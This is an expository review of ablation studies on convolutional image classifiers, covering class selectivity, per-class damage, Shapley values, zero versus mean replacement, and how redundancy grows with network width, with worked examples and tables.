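In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units in a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They trained some copies on the true labels and others on partly or wholly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. They then set more and more units to zero in random order, without retraining, and measured accuracy on the training images, where every network started near 100%. In the two convolutional networks, they zeroed whole channels in the last three layers.

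The networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer deletions than those trained on the true labels. The paper's explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network needs. Among 200 networks with the same architecture trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best also tolerated ablation better than the five that generalised worst. The number of channels a network can spare therefore depends on what it has learned as well as on its width.

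Dropout had a more limited effect. Digit networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels withstood ablation up to roughly the fraction of units that dropout had switched off in training, but deteriorated quickly beyond that. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network makes just enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout.

They then asked whether channels that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. If $\mu_{max}$ is a channel's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its average on all other classes, its class selectivity is

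$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

A channel with an average activation of 2 for the class that activates it most and 0.5 for the rest scores (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.6. The score is 0 if all classes activate the channel equally, and 1 if only one class activates it.

Selective channels were no more important than the others. In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing them raised the test loss less than removing other channels did, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Most of that correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them, or the images that activate them most, may be misleading. But they measured selectivity for classes rather than features. A fur detector that responds to a hundred kinds of animal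 would get a low score, so the result does not show that channels with clear meanings are unimportant.

### What an average over classes hides

Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of test images. If removing a channel lowers accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by 50 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 50/1,000 = 0.05 points. A channel whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by half a point looks ten times as important by this measure.

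Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore repeated the test class by class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, removing channel 115, which responds to beds, lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over the 365 classes, these two drops account for (23 + 15)/365 = 0.10 points, about half of the overall loss. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

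For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, though no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing a more selective channel tended to hurt the worst-affected class more, even though selective channels mattered less to overall accuracy, as Morcos's group had also found.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. A 10-point loss is 20 images on Places, which has 200 test images per class, and only five on ImageNet, which has 50. Zhou and colleagues controlled for much of this problem by rotating the layer, as in the Network Dissection experiments, and removing random mixtures of channels. The worst-affected class lost less accuracy than when they removed actual channels, so chance cannot explain the whole effect.

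The reply explains how a channel can be important and still barely affect overall accuracy on ImageNet or Places. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where Morcos's group found the negative correlation. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 50-point drop in one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points. A better explanation there may be that early channels are less selective and, because all later layers depend on them, more damaging to remove.

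Average accuracy hides similar losses in pruned networks. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that removing half of a network's weights significantly changed results for 170 ImageNet classes, and removing 70% changed them for 372. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost. Some of this kind of damage has causes other than lost capacity. In small intrusion detectors, which work on tables of data instead of images, *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) traced most of it to an avoidable flaw in the common practice of pruning layers separately.

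### Twenty channels for recognising ski resorts

If individual channels matter to particular classes, a network's accuracy on one class might depend mostly on a small group of them. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2020 on VGG-16, trained on 365 kinds of scene. They zeroed each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and ranked the channels by how much accuracy on one class fell. They ranked the channels on training images and ran the final tests on other images, so a channel could not keep a high rank just by luck.

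For ski resorts, the top four channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows accuracy after the researchers removed groups of channels without retraining. Ski-resort accuracy is the balanced accuracy for telling ski resorts from everything else, so guessing would give 50%. Guessing among all 365 classes would give 0.27%.

| Channels removed | Ski-resort accuracy | Accuracy over all classes |
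|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The balanced scores understate the damage, because half of each score comes from rejecting other images. If the network rejects nearly all of those, it recognises about 63% of ski resorts at a score of 81.4%, and about 7% at 53.5%.

The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. About 96% of the layer therefore looks nearly dispensable for any one class. But the whole network needs far more than 20 channels, as the 2.1% shows, because different classes depend on different groups.

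The groups must also overlap. Choosing 20 channels for each of 365 classes makes 7,300 selections from only 512 channels, so the average channel is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. The small loss in overall accuracy is consistent with this overlap. The fall in ski resort accuracy from 63% to 7% would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.15 points, so most of the 0.7-point drop must come from other classes that use the same channels.

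This is good evidence that the rest of the layer can't compensate for losing those 20 channels without retraining, but it doesn't show whether the 20 duplicate one another. If five of them were copies of one snow detector, the experiment would remove or keep all five together, and the results could look the same as if all 20 were different.

Two recent studies found similar small groups in ResNet-50. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) worked backwards from the outputs for 50 random ImageNet classes in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. For each unit already chosen in one layer, it chose up to 4, 8 or 16 channels in the layer below. Masking the chosen channels lowered accuracy much more than masking the same number of random ones, and keeping only the chosen channels preserved much more accuracy than keeping only random ones. The biggest difference was in a late layer of GoogLeNet, where masking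 the chosen channels reduced accuracy almost to zero and masking random ones had little effect.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, chose which channels to remove by how much they raised the score of the network's top class, rather than by their activation, because a strongly active channel can lower a class's score. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together, and matched the groups to classes. In one example, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on black widow spiders but left its accuracy on other classes largely intact. Across all 1,000 classes, eliminating a class required removing fewer channels when they were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation. Choosing by contribution worked best in the deeper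 blocks.

These results support the per-class view, but they don't show that selectivity is a reliable guide to importance in general. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons selective for speckle, a grainy image corruption, and found that restoring only those neurons did not improve image reconstruction.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating channels in a trained network also can't show whether the network needed class-selective channels to learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity matters during the first epochs (passes through the training data). A channel could therefore be useful early in training and removable by the end.

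### Why single removals do not add up

Suppose a network outputs whichever class has the higher score. On a photograph of a dog, two identical channels each add 3 to the score for "dog", for a total of 6, and the score for "cat" is 2. Removing either channel lowers the "dog" score to 3, so the output is still correct. Removing both lowers it to 0, and the network outputs "cat". Removing one channel at a time therefore doesn't reveal that the network needs at least one of the two.

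The separate losses can also add up to more than the joint loss. If "cat" had a score of 4, the network would need both copies. Removing either would cause the mistake, and removing the other as well would do no further harm, so the sum of the separate losses would be twice the joint loss.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units one at a time and in pairs from a small, fully connected digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer. When they removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes it had still classified correctly after losing either unit alone. The network is tiny and not convolutional, but it shows that removing two units together can cause errors in a trained network that removing either one alone does not.

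Testing every combination is impossible in a large network, since even 20 channels have more than a million subsets. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, instead estimated each channel's average effect over many subsets. Their score is the Shapley value, which economists devised for dividing a reward among people who earned it together. Imagine adding channels to an empty network in random order $\pi$. If $S$ is the set already present when channel $i$ arrives, and $V$ is the network's accuracy, the score is

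$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big]$$

In the first dog example, adding either copy first changes the answer from wrong to right, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each copy is added first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas single removal gives both a score of 0. The Shapley value shows that the copies matter, but not that one of them could be removed without making the answer wrong.

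Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values for all 17,216 filters before the final layer of Inception-v3, a successor to InceptionV1. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Most filters can therefore be removed individually, but a very small number are critical to the whole network, and many of those are in early layers.

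They also looked for the filters that matter most to four classes, including zebras and carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values hurt recognition of a class more than removing those that had the largest effects when removed alone. This is evidence from a real convolutional network that removing filters one at a time misses important interactions between them.

### Replacing a channel by zero or by its mean

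Removing a channel's influence means fixing its output at some value, and the choice of value can change the result. A channel's activation on image $x$ can be written as $a(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$, its average plus its variation around that average. Setting the activation to $\mu$ removes only the variation. Setting it to zero also removes the average, which was present when the later layers were trained. If the average is 3 and the next layer gives the channel a weight of 2, setting the activation to zero lowers the next layer's input by 6 on average, while setting it to the mean leaves the average input unchanged.

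For this reason, Ghorbani and Zou replaced each filter's output with its mean. In the other classifier experiments, Morcos's, Zhou's and Bau's groups set channels to zero. Morcos's group had compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 and found that zero did significantly less damage, even though they calculated a separate mean for each position in a channel's map.

They did not explain why, but one possibility is that most channels are silent on most images. Suppose a channel equals 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1. Setting it to 0 changes nothing on 90% of images, while setting it to 1 changes every image. Setting a hundred such channels to their means at once gives the next layer a weak signal from all of them, a pattern that probably never occurred in training. For a channel that is nearly always active, using the mean may well disrupt the network less than using zero.

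Researchers who study language models have compared zero and mean replacement more closely. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Image classifiers may be closer to the GPT-2 case, because after a ReLU a channel's average is above zero unless the channel always outputs zero.

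Replacing a channel with a fixed value can also push the network towards a particular answer, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows for language models. Suppose a channel is 6 on dogs and 2 on cats, and later layers use it to tell them apart. Setting it to 4 removes the distinction without favouring either animal. Setting it to zero, which is even lower than its value on cats, pushes every image towards "cat", so the network may do worse on dogs and better on cats. The channel's mean is 4 only if dogs and cats are equally common in the images used to calculate it.

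A channel can also be replaced with its activation from a randomly chosen image, which at least gives values the channel actually takes, or with the constant that harms the network least. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares both with zero and mean replacement. The least harmful constant is best for testing redundancy, because any remaining drop in performance must come from removing the channel's variation, not from a badly chosen replacement.

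## Random removal in networks of different widths

If a trained network has more channels than it needs, widening it should mostly add removable channels. Casper and colleagues tested this in *Frivolous Units*, earlier titled *Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They counted both removable and linearly dependent channels, because they had shown with constructed networks that the two can occur separately.

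They trained ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and ResNet-56 and a scaled-down AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They trained versions of each network with a quarter, half, one, two and four times the usual number of channels in every layer, except that Inception-v3 was too large for their hardware at twice its usual width, so they also varied the width of one of its layers over the full range. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the widest versions had around 256 times as many weights as the narrowest. In every case, wider versions classified test images at least as well as narrower ones.

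### Two counts and the gain per doubling

Casper and colleagues switched off more and more of a network's units at random, without retraining. They counted how many units they could remove before the predicted label changed for 20% of test images, and took the best of three random draws. This tolerance is generous, since the network may have lost up to 20 percentage points of accuracy by then, but the trends were similar at other tolerances up to 50%.

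This count measures how well a network tolerates random damage. It doesn't show that any particular unit is useless, because the predicted labels can stay the same when all the class scores shrink together.

To measure linear dependence, they ran principal component analysis on each layer's activations. If a layer of 256 channels needs 100 components to explain 95% of the variance, the layer counts as having 156 redundant channels. They averaged the results over layers with equal weight.

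The "gain" is the average factor by which a count grows when the width doubles. For one doubling from width $w$, with $N$ as the count, it is

$$g=\frac{N(2w)}{N(w)}$$

A gain of 2 means the redundant share of channels stays the same when the network's width doubles, and a higher gain means the share grows. For example, if 16 of a layer's 64 channels are redundant, and 40 of 128 are after doubling, the gain is 2.5 and the redundant share rises from 25% to 31%. The number of non-redundant channels also rises, from 48 to 88, so most of the added channels are not redundant.

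Casper and colleagues argue that both gains should be 2 in untrained networks, so anything higher would come from training. This is reasonable for removable units but doubtful for linear dependence. They reason that channels with random weights are uncorrelated on average, but many small correlations can add up. For example, the first layer of their AlexNet applies 5×5 filters to three colour channels, so each output is a weighted sum of 75 numbers. Before the ReLU, the layer can't have more than 75 linearly independent channels, whatever its weights. At least 21 of its usual 96 channels are therefore dependent, and at least 117 of 192 after doubling. The ReLU adds some independent directions, but part of the measured gain could still come from the limited size of the input.

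### Removing positions is not removing channels

The two counts use different definitions of a unit. For linear dependence, a unit is a whole channel, and the positions in its map are separate observations. For removal, each position in each map is a unit, so switching off half the units in a convolutional layer leaves about half the values in each channel. Dropping half the channels would instead remove those channels completely and leave the others intact.

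If 90% of the values in a layer of 512 channels with 7×7 maps are switched off at random, a given channel has a $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.6%, chance of losing all 49 of its values, so only about three channels are lost entirely. The rest keep about five values each. Neighbouring values in a map are often similar, and the next layer's filters combine several of them, so some of each channel's signal is likely to survive. A network can therefore probably tolerate losing scattered values better than losing the same share of whole channels, and the number of values that can be removed doesn't show how many channels one could delete.

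This also makes the two counts harder to compare. In ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, they followed noticeably different trends as width grew. Casper and colleagues take this as evidence that the counts identify different units, but some of the difference could instead come from counting positions in one case and channels in the other.

### What grew with width

Both counts more than doubled with each doubling of width, except the linear dependence count in Inception-v3 and the removability count in ResNet-56 trained on random labels.

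The increase in removable and redundant units varied across the layers of ResNet-18, with no consistent relationship to depth. When Casper and colleagues widened a single layer of Inception-v3, the number of such units rose only in that layer. This suggests that the increase comes from excess capacity within the layer.

Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, used separately or together, had only modest effects on the trends. Both kinds of unit also appeared in small fully connected networks trained on uncorrelated artificial inputs, so they don't depend on the regularities of photographs.

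One dominant principal component can inflate the variance count of redundant channels, and this may matter more in wide networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found that when a residual network is very wide for the amount of training data, one principal component can account for most of the variance in many of its later layers. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated channels with equal variance, explaining 95% of the variance takes 95 components, leaving 5 redundant. If one component instead held 90% of the variance and the other 99 shared the rest equally, 51 components would be enough, and the redundant count would rise to 49 even though the layer still varied in 100 independent directions.

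Widening a network can also add low-variance directions that a 95% variance threshold mostly excludes. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports that as language models' feed-forward layers widen, the number of high-variance directions grows slowly, while a measure that includes the low-variance ones grows almost in proportion to width. If convolutional networks behave similarly, the variance count would exclude many of the new directions as redundant, whether or not the network uses them.

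### Starting weights affect which kind of redundancy appears

Changing only the random starting weights shifted AlexNet from one kind of redundancy towards the other. Casper and colleagues compared three common schemes, which set the variance of the starting weights from the number of inputs to each unit, $n_{in}$, and in one case also the number of outputs, $n_{out}$:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{Glorot}}=\frac{2}{n_{in}+n_{out}},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{LeCun}}=\frac{1}{n_{in}},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{He}}=\frac{2}{n_{in}}$$

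AlexNet's second convolutional layer has 96 input channels, 256 output channels and 5×5 filters, so $n_{in}$ is 2,400 and $n_{out}$ is 6,400. Its starting weights are typically almost twice as large under the He scheme as under the Glorot scheme.

With Glorot initialization, wider AlexNets tolerated losing a larger share of their units, but correlations between channels in the last convolutional layer barely increased. With He initialization, those correlations rose much more, but tolerance did not consistently improve. Someone who measured only one kind of redundancy could therefore conclude that widening had little effect in one of these networks. Drawing the initial weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve gave similar results, so the variance seems to matter more than the shape of the distribution.

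However, larger starting weights don't always lead to more linear dependence. In fully connected networks with 10,000 inputs, the smallest starting weights produced the most. The results show that initialisation matters but don't give a general rule for predicting its effect.

Casper and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and batch size had no discernible effect on either trend. But Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) found in *Stochastic Collapse* that higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units in VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted a unit as lost if its weights were close to zero, or if its incoming and outgoing weights nearly matched another unit's.

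The two findings may be compatible. In Chen's theory, the strength of the random noise in training depends on the ratio between the learning rate and the batch size. Casper's group multiplied both by the same factor, which kept that ratio constant. But Chen's group also found that changing the batch size alone had complicated effects, so the ratio can't be the whole explanation.

Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. When they are nearly identical, the noise in the difference between them is roughly proportional to that difference. If the noise multiplies the difference by 1.5 on one step and 0.5 on the next, the average multiplier is 1, but the difference shrinks to 0.75 of its original size. Training noise can therefore pull units together even when keeping them apart would reduce the training error. This is one proposed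 mechanism by which a wide layer could acquire near copies, though the conditions for it are stricter in networks with residual connections.

### Visualisations of narrow and wide networks

If wide networks contain more redundant units, images of what their units respond to might be harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues checked this by comparing ResNet-18 at a quarter and four times its usual width. They optimised images for eight randomly chosen units at the end of each block and scored each image by total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. They treated smoother images as more interpretable.

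There was no evidence that the narrow network's images were smoother in the first three blocks (p = 0.75, 0.84 and 0.56), but they were smoother in the last block (p = 0.001). A similar comparison of quarter-width and normal Inception-v3 also gave mixed results. The narrow version's images were clearly smoother in four of 12 places, mostly late in the network, but in two others there was strong evidence that they were less smooth. Overall, the evidence slightly favored narrow networks being easier to interpret, but there was no consistent trend.

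Smoothness is a poor proxy for interpretability, because a meaningless blur varies less between neighbouring pixels than a clear picture of fur does. A good score also doesn't rule out duplicate channels, as with the human tests of interpretability.

### Does redundancy explain why width does not hurt accuracy?

Wider networks don't do worse on new images, even though a network with far more weights than training images can memorise the training set. Casper and colleagues suggest that this is because training adjusts a network's effective complexity to the task, partly by making many of the extra units removable or redundant.

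Wide networks don't have to be redundant. They give an example in which the label of each data point is its first number, which always equals the parity of the remaining $N$ numbers. One hidden unit can read the first number directly, but a network could also use $2^N$ units, one for each possible combination of the remaining numbers. With $N = 3$, a network can answer perfectly with either one unit or eight, and the eight-unit network needs all of its units. Trained networks often leave much of their width redundant, which is informative because wide networks could solve a task in ways that use all their units.

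The networks trained on random labels show the limits of this explanation. At normal width or above, they fitted at least 99% of their training labels, which had no pattern that could carry over to new images. Their number of redundant units still more than doubled each time the width doubled. Redundancy therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on new images, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the numbers of non-removable and non-redundant units grew with width in every network, but less than doubled each time the width doubled. Wider networks therefore did use more units, although the subtitle of *Frivolous Units*, "Wider Networks Are Not Really That Wide", is fair as a description of proportions.

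Later studies agree that wider networks use more in absolute terms but disagree on whether they use a smaller share. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) removed individual weights without retraining, smallest first, until accuracy fell by 5%. The table shows the percentage of weights left at that point.

| Network | 0.1× width | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 5× |
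|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 70.6 | 50.7 | 43.3 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Small convolutional, Adam optimiser | 77.8 | 54.0 | 43.0 | 36.4 | – |
| Small convolutional, Adagrad optimiser | 55.8 | 32.1 | 29.3 | 29.5 | – |
| Small residual network | 55.0 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 54.4 | – |

The fully connected network and the convolutional one trained with Adam fit the pattern in *Frivolous Units*, but the residual network needed about the same share at every width. Doubling that network's width doubled its number of weights, whereas doubling the width of every convolution in an ordinary residual network would roughly quadruple the number, so the result may not carry over to ResNet-18. Schoots and colleagues also trained without weight decay. Casper's residual networks used it, and Doimo's group found that interchangeable groups of channels formed in the last layer only with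 it.

Pruning by weight size may also miss some redundancy. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks of increasing width to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Once they were as wide as the teacher, the number of directions in weight space needed to preserve their behaviour grew much more slowly, but the number of weights kept by three pruning methods continued to rise. The constant share in Schoots's residual network is therefore weak evidence that it needed all its remaining weights.

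The pattern Casper's group reported is especially clear in a simple arithmetic task. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), widening a layer from 32 to 2,048 units raised the effective number of units in use from 30 to 332 but lowered their share of the layer from 94% to 16%. With a modified training rule, the widest network used almost all its units, and accuracy was at least 96% in both cases. The amount of redundancy therefore depended on how the network learned as well as on the task.

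Extra width can still be useful. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several widths. They combined the last-layer features of enough narrow networks to have at least as many total weights as one wide network, then tried to reconstruct the wide network's features by regression. Half-width networks reconstructed them well, but networks with an eighth or a sixteenth of the width did much worse than a second wide network. A linear probe was also less accurate on the combined narrow features, and adding the part of the wide network's features that the narrow ones could not reconstruct improved its accuracy.

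Duzgun and colleagues built an artificial task to show how this could happen. Each input contains five signals $s_1,\dots,s_5$, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of $s_1+s_2+s_3s_4s_5$. Learning $s_1$ alone gives 75% accuracy, but learning $s_3$ and $s_4$ without $s_5$ is no better than guessing. A network therefore has to keep units sensitive to $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$ until it can combine them. Narrow networks start with few such units and tend to lose them during training. Combining 120 networks with 250 first-layer units each gave 74% accuracy on test data, while one network with 30,000 first-layer units reached 100%. In this task, many spare units at the start allow a network to learn the product, even if it could do without most of them after training.

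## Splitting a layer's channels into random groups

Doimo's and Nanda's teams each kept a random group of channels in a network's last hidden layer and discarded the rest. Doimo's team kept the original classifier, while Nanda's team trained a new linear probe for every group. This difference is largely why the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet looks highly redundant in Nanda's study but has no interchangeable groups in Doimo's.

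### Groups that work without retraining

Doimo and colleagues drew 500 random groups of channels of each size and, for each group, set all the other channels to zero. The critical size is the smallest group size with which the network still classifies almost all the training images correctly. Dividing the layer's width by the critical size gives how many separate groups of that size fit in the layer.

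| Network and task | Units in the last layer | Critical size | Groups that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, odd or even digits | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| 28-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| 28-layer residual network, CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes of small photographs as CIFAR-10 (100 instead of 10), but its critical size is only twice as large. These sizes are approximate because accuracy improves gradually as groups grow. An appendix to the paper gives critical sizes of 64 channels for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100, which would allow eight groups in each layer. But in the CIFAR-10 training run that Doimo and colleagues describe in detail, groups of 128 reached zero training error and groups of 64 did not, so four or five groups is the safer count for that layer.

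A group that fits the training images still loses some accuracy on new ones. If $E(w)$ is the test error of a group of $w$ channels and $E_\infty$ the error of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks, then above the critical size

$$E(w)-E_\infty \propto w^{-1/2}$$

A group four times as large therefore has half the excess error. A group of $w$ channels also has roughly the same test error as a separately trained network whose last layer has $w$ channels. On CIFAR-10, networks with 128 and 512 channels in the last layer reach 95.2% and 96.1% accuracy, so keeping a random quarter of the 512 should lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

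Doimo and colleagues interpret the square root as a sign of averaging. If every channel gives an independent, noisy estimate of the same thing, the standard deviation of the average of $w$ estimates is proportional to $1/\sqrt{w}$. But the variance is proportional to $1/w$, and it isn't obvious whether the classification error should follow the standard deviation or the variance. Earlier work they cite found an exponent of −1 for networks trained without weight decay. The exponent by itself is therefore weak evidence of averaging.

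In a more direct test, they used regression to reconstruct all the activations in the layer from those in a random group. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, rose almost in proportion to group size up to about 20 channels for CIFAR-10 and 60 for CIFAR-100, then levelled off near 1 long before the group included the whole layer.

They also checked whether the prediction errors for different channels were correlated. If a group contains nothing that separates cats from dogs, the regression will mispredict every channel that does, and those channels' errors will rise and fall together. The errors were correlated for groups below the critical size but almost uncorrelated for larger groups, which suggests that the larger groups were missing only noise specific to each channel. However, $R^2$ gives most weight to high-variance signals, so a larger group could still lack a rare signal.

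### Where interchangeable groups do not form

The groups become interchangeable late in training. In the CIFAR-10 run, the correlation between prediction errors fell until about epoch 160, when the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, the larger groups did too, and test error fell slightly.

When Doimo and colleagues trained the same network without weight decay, the prediction errors stayed correlated throughout and the square-root pattern did not appear. One possible reason is that a penalty on squared weights favours spreading a signal over many channels. The penalty is 1 if a classifier reads a signal from one channel with a weight of 1, but only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 if it reads the signal from ten copies with weights of 0.1 each. This explanation is incomplete, because weight decay also penalises the weights that produce the copies.

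On ImageNet they found no interchangeable groups. They trained versions of ResNet-50 with up to four times the usual width, which gives 8,192 channels in the last layer. The widest still misclassified about 8% of its training images. The correlation between prediction errors did not fall during training. A random half of the layer, 4,096 channels, could not reconstruct the rest as well as groups did on CIFAR, so even this layer was too narrow to hold two complete groups.

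Doimo and colleagues conclude that 8,192 channels are too few to encode everything relevant to ImageNet more than once. They may be right, but the network also never reached zero training error, and on the smaller datasets groups were interchangeable only in networks that did. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Widening only the last layer of a narrow residual network didn't improve test error on CIFAR-10. The reverse experiment used DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. The final layer stayed at 128 channels while everything else was widened. Test error kept falling, and a random 16 of the 128 channels were enough to fit more than 99.5% of the training images. Without the 128-channel limit, the critical size for this architecture was in the hundreds. So the number of channels in a complete group depends on both the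 task and how the network packs information into its channels.

### Training a new probe on each group

Nanda and colleagues asked how useful a random group is for a new task, using networks already trained on ImageNet. Their score is the largest share of units that one can discard while keeping a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the full accuracy. If $\overline{T}_f$ is the average test accuracy of probes on random groups of $f$ units, and $T_W$ the accuracy with all $W$ units, then

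$$\mathrm{DR}(\delta)=1-\frac{f_\delta}{W},\qquad f_\delta=\min\Big\{f:\frac{\overline{T}_f}{T_W}\ge\delta\Big\}$$

Suppose a probe on all 2,048 units scores 80%. With $\delta=0.9$, a group has to reach 72%. If the smallest group size that averages at least 72% is 512, the redundancy score is 1 − 512/2,048 = 0.75. Nanda and colleagues tested only some sizes, with five random groups for each, so their redundancy scores are approximate.

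The table shows the share of units that could be discarded while keeping 90% of the full accuracy. Flowers has 102 kinds of flower, and Pets has 37 breeds of cat and dog.

| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

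Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units. The results broadly fit this, but ResNet-50 needs very different numbers of units for CIFAR-100 and Flowers, about 1,020 for one and 1,640 for the other, even though the two have almost the same number of classes. Pets may be easy because ImageNet also includes many dog breeds.

The number of units a task needs also depends on the network. For Flowers, ResNet-18 needs about 260 units to keep 90% of its own full accuracy, while ResNet-50 needs more than six times as many. Wide ResNet-50 can lose more units than ResNet-50 on every dataset. Its penultimate layer is the same size, but it has more channels inside its blocks. The extra width isn't necessarily the cause, since the two networks may also differ in how they were trained.

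In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues report that small random groups also do well on ImageNet itself and on Places365, a large collection of scenes. This is compatible with Doimo's negative result on ImageNet, because the probe test is easier to pass. At $\delta=0.9$, a group can lose a tenth of the accuracy and still pass, whereas Doimo's groups had to reproduce the whole layer.

Another appendix applies the probe test to the outputs of earlier residual blocks in ResNet-50. In the earliest layers, accuracy levelled off after very few units. But probes on those layers are less accurate even with every unit, so a small group has less accuracy to match. The probe also takes its input directly from the layer, so the result doesn't show that the later blocks could work with so few units.

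### What changes the score

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it, greatly increases the redundancy. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, two random groups, each with 10% of the units, had a CKA similarity of about 0.8. An ordinary ResNet-50 needed groups of 20% to reach that level. The new probes also needed fewer units after adversarial training. Nanda and colleagues treated the probe as the harder test because its accuracy varied a lot between datasets, while CKA hardly varied.

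They expected that dropout and DeCov, a penalty on correlations between units, would increase the redundancy by forcing different parts of the layer to work independently. They trained eight versions of ResNet-50 with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and one with DeCov, and found almost no effect on the redundancy. The dropout result is fairly convincing because the rates cover a wide range. They tested only one DeCov setting, so a stronger penalty might still have an effect.

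When the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 was narrowed to eight units, a probe needed nearly all of them. Nanda and colleagues also tested a network trained so that its first 8 units, first 16, first 32 and so on would each work as a complete representation. These first units did better than random ones when the groups were very small, but random groups soon caught up as size increased. From these and the dropout results, they suggested that the redundancy is a natural consequence of a wide layer.

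As with single removals, average accuracy doesn't show which classes are most affected. Nanda and colleagues measured the differences between classes with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and found that a few classes accounted for a disproportionate share of the losses. With the smallest groups, the probes' outputs were nearly the same for every image.

### How different channels can form interchangeable groups

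It may seem that if any fifth of a layer will do, the layer must contain five copies of everything. It need not contain a single copy. Suppose a layer carries only two underlying signals, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and four channels mix them in different ways:

$$x_1=z_1+z_2,\quad x_2=z_1-z_2,\quad x_3=2z_1+z_2,\quad x_4=z_1+3z_2$$

If $z_1=1$ and $z_2=2$, the channel values are 3, −1, 4 and 7. No channel is a multiple of another, but any two determine the rest. For example, the last two give $2z_1+z_2=4$ and $z_1+3z_2=7$, so $z_1=1$ and $z_2=2$. A thousand such channels could all differ, and any two would still determine the rest. Real channels are noisy, and ReLU removes negative values, so a group needs more channels than there are signals.

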